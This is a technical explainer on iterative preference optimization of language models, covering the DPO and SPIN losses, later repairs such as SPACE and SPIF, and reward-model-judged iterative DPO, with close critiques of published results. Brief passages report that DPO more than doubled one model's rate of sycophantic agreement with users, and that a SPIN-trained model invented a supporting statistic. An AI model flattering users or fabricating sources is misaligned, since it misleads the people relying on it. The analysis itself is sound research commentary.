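# Iterative preference optimization against a model's own earlier checkpoints

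## Preference pairs, checkpoints and rounds

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model in rounds on comparisons between answers. At the start of a round, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) answers a set of prompts. Some of its answers become the rejected answers in preference pairs. The chosen answers may come from a person, a stronger model, or a better attempt by the same checkpoint. Training makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, and the next round starts from the updated model. M0 is the starting model, and Mt is the model after round t. Many papers call a round an "iteration", and some number the first one 0.

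The idof training a model against its earlier versions comes from games. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned this way in 1959, as did TD-Gammon for backgammon in the 1990s, and AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in 2017 without studying human games. The rules of a game determine who wins, but a written answer has to be compared with another by a person or a program, and preference training supplies that comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a loss, DPO, that made preference training almost as simple as ordinary fine-tuning. In the same year, Singh and colleagues trained models on their own outputs using right-or-wrong feedback. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) then introduced SPIN, which trains each new model to prefer human answers over those of its predecessor.

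### From demonstrations to pairs

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer by imitation. For each prompt x with a good answer y, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where π is the policy: the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that the model emits one at a time. Nothing in this loss refers to a bad answer.

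Imitation can stop improving a model. In *Olmo 3*, the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that had already been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on answers from a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained the checkpoint on pairs of answers, one from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9. They guess that the 32B answers were weaker than what the checkpoint had already seen, so copying them did harm, while the difference between a fair answer and a poor one still carried information. However, the score for following precise instructions dropped from 79.7 to 75.2.

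A preference pair is a prompt x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). The judge, which ranks the two answers, may be a person, a reward model (a network trained to score answers), a program that checks the result, another language model, or the model being trained.

### The DPO loss

For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

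Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; π_ref is the reference model, a frozen model against which the loss measures the policy's change; and β is the penalty strength. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, each relative to the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first fit a reward model r(x, y) to human preferences, then look for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.) This problem has an exact solution:

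$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

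$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that y_w beats y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers share a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels in the subtraction. The probability then depends only on the policy and the reference, with no separate reward model, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss.

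The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$$

with r̂ standing for β log(π/π_ref), the reward that the policy implies for each answer. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, with a force of β times the weight w. The weight approaches 1 where the implied rewards rank the pair the wrong way round and 0 where they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

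For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen answer and −35 to the rejected answer.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | β × bracket | Loss | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (equal to the reference) | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Later, case A | −38 | −43 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Later, case B | −44 | −49 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

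At the start, the rejected answer is about 148 times as likely as the chosen one, but the weight is a neutral 0.5 because the loss measures only changes relative to the reference. In case A, the chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 8, a difference of 10. In case B, both answers have become less likely, and the chosen one is now about 55 times less likely than when training began. The loss is the same in both cases because DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two changes, not on how likely either answer becomes.

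Some developers correct for this weakness. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for specialist domains such as law, describes adding the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. The SFT term gets a large coefficient where the chosen answer is strictly right, and a small or zero one where the preference is a matter of style.

The example also shows that a larger β makes the weight fall sooner. The bracket must reach about 46 before the weight falls to 0.01 at β = 0.1, but only 4.6 at β = 1, so with the larger value the pair's gradient shrinks while the policy is still close to the reference. Published values of β are not always directly comparable, because some versions of the loss average the log-ratios over tokens, whereas the original sums them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model family, gives β = 25 for an averaged loss, which is equivalent to β = 0.1 for a summed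 loss on a pair of 250-token answers.

### Four jobs for an old checkpoint

A checkpoint can generate the rejected answers, serve as the reference model, provide the starting weights for training, or judge answers. Papers on "iterative DPO" and "self-play" assign these roles differently, and the differences are often not clear from their titles.

The original DPO recipe ideally uses a single SFT model to generate the answers, initialize training and serve as the reference, while people judge the answers. When the model that generated a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. SPIN uses Mt for the same three roles in every round and needs no judge, since the human answer is always preferred. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolkit for large-scale training, implements SPIN with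 a reference that stays frozen during each round and is updated to the trained weights at the end. Self-rewarding methods also use the model as the judge.

Not every method labelled "SPIN" works this way. In the SPIN recipe in the documentation of verl, another training library, the current model generates both responses in each pair, and a rule-based check of mathematics answers chooses between them. The recipe uses no human demonstrations. The documentation describes the algorithm as online DPO inspired by SPIN, so a user who reports its results as "SPIN results" has tested a different algorithm.

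| Method | Writes the rejected answers | Reference | Starting weights | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | SFT model | SFT model | SFT model | People |
| SPIN, Chen and colleagues | Mt | Mt | Mt | None: the human answer wins |
| "SPIN" recipe, verl | Current policy | Earlier copy, refreshed at intervals if the user chooses | Instruction-tuned model | Answer-checking rule |

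Preference pairs often mix answers from different sources. For part of its data, *Thomson* ranks answers from a pool of open models and takes the best as the chosen answer. The rejected answer is either the runner-up or, to keep the data close to the policy, the answer from the model being trained, provided that it ranked third or lower. For another part, subject experts corrected the answers of an early exploratory model, and each original became the rejected answer. In the Olmo 3 experiment above, no Olmo checkpoint wrote any of the answers.

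### How often the answers change

Offline training uses pairs made once, before training starts. Iterative training regenerates the answers at the start of each round, so they come from a model at most one round old. Online training regenerates them for every batch of a few hundred prompts. Regenerating the answers reduces staleness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a policy drifts away from the text in its pairs during training, until the loss is adjusting the probabilities of answers the policy would rarely write. Answers sampled from the current model, or a slightly older copy, are called on-policy data.

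An offline set can still start out on-policy if the SFT model wrote its responses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, describes a problem that came from the chosen responses. Human-written refusals of unsafe requests were improbable under the SFT model, and training the model to prefer them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. Refusals written by the model itself caused neither problem.

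Online training takes the most compute of the three. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, each step used 256 prompts and sampled 12 answers to each, for a total of about 2.9 million answers over 948 steps. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored the answers for helpfulness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair, and the DPO loss on these pairs was used to update the weights. A third of the machines ran only the judge, and the run still finished in under 12 hours.

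The same report compares offline and online DPO directly, starting from one SFT checkpoint. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as word limits, offline DPO barely changed the score (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. On Multi-IF, which spreads the instructions over several turns, the offline version gained three points and the online version seven. This is good evidence for the online recipe as a whole, but it does not show how much fresh answers contributed, because the offline pairs came from 24 other models and were scored by a different judge. The recipe also needed a change at 70 billion parameters, where online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers and the developers had to add an offline stage before it.

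### What the usual scores can miss

Four kinds of measurement recur in this literature. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers to 805 single-turn prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for answer length, because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard uses a similar comparison on 500 harder prompts from real users, but its original win rate has no length adjustment. In MT-Bench, a language model scores answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Accuracy tests, such as sets of mathematics problems, check a final answer by comparing it with a known one or by running a program.

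All of the first three depend on their judge's preferences. If the training judge shares those preferences, the score can rise without the answers improving, so it is useful to have a held-out judge that played no part in making the pairs. Changing the judge also changes the scale. *Apertus 1.5* uses a Llama model to judge AlpacaEval and warns that scores from a substitute judge are not directly comparable with the original leaderboard. Longer answers can also raise scores that aren't adjusted for length. Preference training raised the 70B Apertus model's AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4 while its answers grew from 253 to 495 tokens. The developers interpret the growth as a recovery from overly terse answers after reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the scores and lengths alone don't show how much of the gain came from better answers rather than longer ones.

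MT-Bench is also small, with only 80 questions. Shen and colleagues report that a 70B model's score rose from 7.96 to 8.13 after RLHF, but without repeated runs, a difference that small is weak evidence of improvement.

Accuracy tests don't depend on the judge's preferences, but they measure only the final answer, and a model can fail them for mundane reasons, such as a token limit that cuts off a long solution. Accuracy also changes independently of chat scores. In the 32B Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, reinforcement learning after DPO raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 23.3 to 57.9 but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.7 to 59.8.

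Some changes appear on none of these scales. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with its user at each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO stage of the 7B Instruct model also raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3. Benchmarks can also miss improvements. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain on public benchmarks when they applied online DPO to their 3B reasoning model, but they released that version because people preferred it in internal tests.

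### Do developers still use it?

By 2025 attention had shifted to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training reinforces whatever passed. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recent efforts to build thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, had left out preference training. They tested whether it still helped. On their 7B model, the benchmark average was 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, 72.7 with DPO added, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Each figure is from a single run, so the ordering of the middle two means little. The advantage of using both is more believable because the model with both stages beat the one that skipped DPO on eight of the ten tests and trailed it by half a point or less on the other two.

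Several other reports put DPO before reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did so with on-policy pairs. *Limite 1B* (2026) has a DPO stage before a series of reinforcement learning runs, and *Thomson* uses two successive DPO stages instead of a separate SFT stage, which its developers found could quickly damage general ability. By contrast, the 8B and 14B Ministral reasoning models went through online DPO after reinforcement learning, to repair their conversational ability, and improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The judge saw only the final answers, not the reasoning. In Apertus, online DPO after reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's IFEval score by another 3.8 points, although the reinforcement learning stage had already trained on that kind of task with an exact checker.

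Offline DPO straight after SFT is also still common. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate preference datasets for its two model sizes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs unchanged, so the model being trained wrote none of its own rejected answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also uses pairs from Olmo 3, but reports that naive DPO converged and left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had not caused this problem in a conventional model. Instella-MoE routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, and DPO preserved its reasoning only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between these sub-networks.

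Developers still use preference optimization, but few of these recipes use the form that most research from 2023 to 2025 studied, with three or four separate rounds and a frozen checkpoint between them. Developers mostly run one offline stage or shrink the round to a single batch. Some don't use DPO at all. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists three stages of reinforcement learning, the last of them RLHF, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which several specialised teacher models correct the student on its own outputs. The companies with the strongest closed models publish too little about their post-training to show which of these approaches they use.

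## Human demonstrations against the last checkpoint's answers

A developer who has run supervised fine-tuning already has a supply of chosen answers, namely the demonstrations. SPIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs nothing else. One round has four steps:

1. The last checkpoint, Mt, writes an answer to each prompt in a set of demonstrations.
2. The demonstration becomes the chosen answer and Mt's answer the rejected one. Nobody checks which is better.
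3. Training starts from Mt's weights, with a frozen copy of Mt as the reference, and lowers the DPO loss on these pairs.
4. The trained model, Mt+1, writes the rejected answers for the next round.

### The two-player game

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. The first player is a scoring function f(x, y) that should give demonstrations higher scores than Mt's answers. Fitting it means lowering

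$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

where y is the demonstration, y′ is Mt's answer, and 𝔼 averages over prompts and answers. Maximising the plain difference in scores would have no limit, since f could send the score of y′ towards minus infinity. The logistic loss ℓ flattens out once the difference is large.

The second player is a new policy, which should produce high-scoring answers without moving far from Mt. It maximises the average of f minus β times its KL divergence from Mt. This is the RLHF problem with f in place of the reward model, so the solution has the same form:

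$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". Now restrict f to functions of the form β log(π/π_t). The best policy for such a score is π itself, so fitting the score already trains the policy, and the second player's move amounts to copying the weights. Substituting this f into the first player's loss gives

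$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with Mt as the reference. The derivation requires only that y and y′ come from different sources, not that anyone preferred y to y′.

Chen and colleagues prove that, if some setting of the weights can reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, the loop can stop only when the model matches that distribution. If Mt already matches it, Mt minimises the loss for every β, and another round changes nothing. If it doesn't, some other policy has a lower loss for a suitably chosen β (the proof uses a small one). The theorem doesn't show that the loop reaches this point.

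### One ideal round

A second theorem describes the path. If training found the exact minimum of the loss, the new model would be

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p_t is the probability under Mt and p_data the probability under the demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrations give A 80% of the time, and M0 gives each answer half of the time. With β = 2, the update multiplies A's probability by √(0.8/0.5) ≈ 1.26 and B's by √(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.63. After rescaling, A has 66.7%. The next two rounds bring it to 73.9% and 77.1%.

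Whether the loop reaches 80% at all depends on β. Chen and colleagues don't state the condition, but it follows from their formula. Let d_t be the log-odds of A against B under Mt, minus the same log-odds under the data. Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$d_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) d_t$$

The gap shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires β > 1/2. At β = 1, the model matches the data exactly after a single round. When β is between 1/2 and 1, each round overshoots by less than the last, and when β is below 1/2, each round overshoots by more. With more than two answers, the same factor applies to every pair.

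| β | Factor | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 50% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 50% | 94.1% | 50% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 50% | over 99.99% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The paper's appendix gives β = 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. The formula predicts that the model should have swung from one extreme to the other in the first three rounds, but it didn't, probably because real training stops long before the exact minimum. At β = 0.1, that minimum is ten times as far from Mt, in log-odds, as the data are. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs in very small steps, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, later 1 × 10⁻⁷.

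The training set also differs from the theory in having only one demonstration for each prompt. A model that can tell the two answers apart on every pair can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the margins, without ever reaching a minimum.

The first steps of a round are close to ordinary SFT. Every pair starts with a weight of 1/2, and the gradient from the rejected answers averages to zero over Mt's own samples because a model's probabilities sum to one. That leaves β/2 times the SFT gradient, and SPIN departs from SFT only as the policy moves away from Mt. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far a round moves the policy at least as much as β does, so there is no reason to expect training to convergence at β = 0.1 to reproduce the published results.

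### The 2024 experiment

The starting model was a Zephyr-7B checkpoint, made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the UltraChat200k dialogues. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 of the same dialogues and kept the first turn of each. The answers, which they call human-annotated, came from OpenAI's Turbo models. The experiment therefore trained a 7B model to match the output of another company's model, and it provides little evidence about demonstrations that people wrote.

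The paper numbers the first round 0, so its "iteration 0" produced M1. That round used 50,000 pairs. Each later round combined 50,000 new pairs with those from the previous round, so half of its rejected answers came from a checkpoint one step older than the reference. This also departs from the theory, which takes every rejected answer from Mt. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including less than six hours to generate the answers.

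| Model | Six-test average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (SFT) | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| M1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| M2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| M3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| M4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not given |
| DPO from M0 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | not given |

The average covers six tests from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. Nearly four fifths of the gain comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about a point.

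The gains shrank from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit. They may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β fiftyfold for the last one. Those changes would have made the gains shrink anyway.

They also tested whether new rounds were needed. Training longer on the first round's pairs helped for two epochs, then added little, and never reached M2's score. Another epoch of plain SFT lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23. The second round therefore improved the score more than extra epochs did, but the cause is harder to identify because that round had fresh rejected answers, a new reference model and twice as many pairs.

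The DPO model in the comparison was trained from the same checkpoint on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4. SPIN, which used no preference labels, scored half a point lower than the DPO model after one round and 0.8 points higher after two. However, the DPO data were meant to train the model to give answers that readers prefer, and none of the six tests measures that. The two methods can also be combined. Applying DPO to M4 raised the reported average to 64.05, but the six scores printed beside it average 64.7, so the table contains a mistake.

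Anyone who repeats the experiment should expect somewhat different numbers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) report on their code page that the public Zephyr checkpoint changed after their runs, and that they replaced incorrect datasets in April 2024, three months after the paper first appeared. They add that a different version of the evaluation software gives different scores, though the trend should stay the same. The default configuration also trains for three epochs, whereas the paper describes two.

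### A rerun on Llama 3.1-8B

The trend didn't hold when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran four rounds of SPIN on Llama 3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used SPIN as a baseline for their own method in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (SFT) | 8.73 | 1,324 | 6.3 | 4.81 |
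| M1 | 5.63 | 1,712 | 3.7 | 4.68 |
| M2 | 7.09 | 1,150 | 3.8 | 5.01 |
| M3 | 4.97 | 1,705 | 3.5 | 4.76 |
| M4 | 8.93 | 1,404 | 4.7 | 5.11 |

The first two columns are AlpacaEval 2 scores. With 805 prompts and win rates this low, sampling error is around one point, so these scores don't distinguish M0 from M4. The model got worse on Arena-Hard. Only the MT-Bench result is consistent with the Zephyr experiment, and its gain of 0.30 is much smaller than the 0.84 Zephyr had gained by its third round.

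Part of the disagreement is about what the tests measure. Most of Zephyr's published gains were on tests with a known right answer, while in the rerun's main tests a judge picks which of two chat answers it prefers. A change in a model could raise its scores on the first kind of test without affecting its scores on the second.

The rerun was also far smaller. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 or 5,000 new prompts per round (their description supports both figures) for one epoch at a batch size of 32, which comes to about 500 to 625 training steps over all four rounds. Zephyr's first round alone had about 1,560 steps, and each later round had twice that. Researchers seldom tune a competitor's baseline much, and this one kept β at 0.1 in every round.

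The demonstrations also differed. They were highly ranked answers that volunteers wrote for Open Assistant and high-scoring model outputs from UltraFeedback. Llama may have had less to gain from these than Zephyr had from UltraChat. It could still improve, though, since a loop in which it judged its own answers raised its length-controlled win rate to 19.92.

The answer lengths go up, down, up and down again over the rounds. This would happen if each round overshot its target, as the ideal update does when β is too small. A variant of SPIN in the same paper uses the lowest-scoring of several answers as the rejected one, and its answer lengths alternate in the same way. But both variants probably saw the same batches of prompts in the same order, so a difference between the batches could also explain the pattern. Repeating the run at β = 1 would help decide between these explanations.

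### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, classify SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, an older family of methods from robotics. In these methods, one component learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and another trains the learner to earn that reward. SPIN does both with a single network, since its reward is β log(π/π_t).

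Methods in this family usually include a penalty that keeps the reward from growing too large. SPIN has none, so its implicit reward can grow without limit. This matters most on prompts where the model's answer is as good as the demonstration, or better. The pair then carries no useful information about quality, but the loss still falls as the margin widens. In Li and colleagues' training curves, SPIN's gradient norm starts near 10,000 and falls to about 0.0001, so the model makes very large updates early in the round and hardly any later.

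Their convergence theorem shows why bounding the reward would help. The distance from equilibrium after K rounds is at most proportional to R²/√K, where R is the largest reward allowed, so doubling R takes sixteen times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The theorem is a weak guide to practice, though, because it covers the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers use the last one, and because it applies to a version with a linear loss instead of SPIN's logistic one.

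Li and colleagues' repair, which they call SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with squared errors:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \frac1c\right]^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} + \frac1c\right]^2$$

A further term, omitted here, keeps the policy closer to Mt. The loss pulls the reward of each demonstration towards 1/c and that of each generated answer towards −1/c, where c is a constant the developer chooses. Overshooting the target now raises the loss as much as falling short of it. The penalty behind this loss corresponds to the χ² divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, and under it the best possible reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the reported runs, the gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100.

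### Scoring each answer separately

In *SPACE*, an earlier repair, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so if the generated answer were identical to the demonstration, the loss would be constant and every setting of the weights would be equally good. They blame this for SPIN's instability. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because it requires identical answers. When the two distributions match but the individual answers differ, the loss is not constant, and by Chen and colleagues' theorem, leaving the model unchanged minimises it.

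Measurements from the first round of SPIN show that the reward of the human demonstrations fell. The gap between the demonstrations and the generated answers widened only because the reward of the generated answers fell faster. The model was becoming less likely to write the answers it was supposed to imitate, a weakness that SPIN inherits from DPO.

SPACE treats every answer as a separate classification problem, in which the model has to label it as a demonstration or as its own. With equal numbers of each, the loss is

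$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log\sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss now rises when a demonstration becomes less likely, no matter how much the other answer's probability falls. The demonstrations' reward rose in the first round of training and then stayed near zero.

On Mistral-7B, five rounds of SPACE raised the average score on ten tests from 48.42 to 52.43, while SPIN's average moved between 47.82 and 49.33 and ended at 48.57. SPACE's largest gains were on IFEval (23.63 to 35.90), TruthfulQA (42.62 to 51.86) and GSM8K (37.68 to 46.02). On Zephyr, SPIN improved at first and then declined. Generating three or seven answers per demonstration instead of one helped SPACE in the first round, but the advantage was gone by the third, and generating seven almost quadrupled the training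 time.

Some of SPACE's advantage may not come from separate scoring. Its log-ratios have no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Its ideal update matches the data distribution in a single round, as SPIN's would at that value. A fair test would include SPIN with β = 1.

Li and colleagues compared all of these methods on newer models, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples, using five random seeds. The table gives the average of their published scores on four tests (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) after three rounds.

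| Starting model | Before | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

Three rounds of SPIN ended within 0.2 points of ordinary SFT on all three models, despite the extra generation and training. Both repairs did better, but by less than two points, and the advantage was smallest on the largest model. SPACE's lead over SPIN is much narrower here than in its own paper, mainly because these four tests leave out IFEval and GSM8K. On the same four tests, its lead in the earlier Mistral experiment was also only about a point.

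T-SPIN, another repair, brings answers from the starting model into the loss as well.

### A ceiling on quality

The loop stops changing the model once the model matches the demonstrations, so it does not train the model to surpass them. Chen and colleagues concede this in their conclusion, and Li and colleagues extend the point to every method that imitates a fixed target.

The problem can begin well before the model reaches the ceiling. Answers vary in quality, so a model that is worse than the demonstrations on average will still answer some prompts better than they do. On those prompts SPIN trains it to prefer the worse answer, and the share of such prompts grows as the model improves. The Olmo 3 experiment with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B answers shows that mediocre chosen answers can be useful if the rejected ones are clearly worse. SPIN can't guarantee that difference, because its rejected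 answers come from the model it is trying to improve.

SPIN therefore suits a developer who has no judge and whose demonstrations are much better than the model's own answers. A developer training a 7B model on a set of OpenAI outputs in early 2024 was roughly in this situation. It is less common now that open models start out much stronger.

### Learning the marks of a source

The other objection is that the loss rewards any feature that distinguishes human demonstrations from the last checkpoint's answers, whether or not it makes an answer better. If demonstrations tend to be shorter or to open with a certain phrase, the model can lower the loss by copying that feature.

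Examples in the SPIN paper show this. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration contains a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data on "horsham", with a small h, and a suggestion to look up official statistics. M0 writes "Horsham" correctly. M1, M2 and M3 all begin by disclaiming access to current data, and all write the names of towns in lower case. Despite copying the disclaimer and the bad capitalisation, M3 then cites a 2019 PwC report with a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which nothing in the prompt supports. An example about Southampton shows the same switch to lower case after one round.

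The model also learned some substance. In another example, M0 says that two different addresses in Bonn are the same place. M1 repeats the mistake and adds invented details, while M2 and M3 correct it. But the paper doesn't say whether these prompts were in the training set. If they were, the model could have memorized the correction. The benchmark scores are ambiguous too. A gain of 12 points on GSM8K alongside a slightly lower MMLU score could mean that the model reasons better with the knowledge it has, or that it has learned to format its answers so the scoring program can read them.

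The collapse of SPIN's gradient in Li and colleagues' curves fits the objection. The gradient vanishes only when the model very confidently tells the demonstration from the generated answer in nearly every pair. It could not do this by quality alone, because some of the generated answers must be about as good as the demonstrations. It must have been relying on signs of whether a person or a model wrote the answer, or on its memory of particular demonstrations, and neither helps it answer a new prompt.

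## Ranking each round's answers with an outside judge

SPIN can't take a model past its demonstrations, because they are always the chosen answers. A developer who has some outside means of telling better answers from worse can drop the demonstrations and take both halves of every pair from the latest checkpoint. One round then goes as follows:

1. Mt writes several answers to each prompt, typically between 5 and 30.
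2. The judge scores the answers or compares them with each other.
3. The best answer becomes the chosen one and the worst the rejected one. A prompt whose answers all rank equal produces no pair.
4. Training on these pairs gives Mt+1, which writes the answers for the next round.

Most papers call this iterative DPO. The quality of the demonstrations no longer limits the result. But the judge has to rank the answers correctly, and Mt has to write a good one at least occasionally, since the judge can only pick from what Mt produces.

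### Reward models

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published *RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe for this loop with a reward model as the judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to get M0 and trained a reward model of the same size on public preference data. Each of three rounds used 20,000 prompts. The checkpoint wrote half of its answers at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random). The paper gives the number of answers per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Each round started from the last checkpoint but kept M0 as the reference, whereas SPIN replaces its reference every round. Restarting from M0 each time would have doubled the training time, and they saw no loss from continuing from the last checkpoint instead.

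The best of several answers is still fairly typical for the model. If the judge picks the best of n samples, the KL divergence between the picked answers and the policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8. A demonstration can be far less probable under the model than these picked answers, as the human-written refusals in the Index experiment were.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
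|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (SFT) | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 | 79.8 |
| M3 (iterative DPO) | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 | 80.7 |

Offline DPO accounts for more than half of the gain on every test in the table. Iteration adds a large further gain on the two chat tests that compare answers but less than a point on GSM8K, and Dong and colleagues describe the effect as an adjustment of style. Offline preference sets usually contain answers from other models, so this comparison probably changes which models wrote the answers as well as how recent the answers are.

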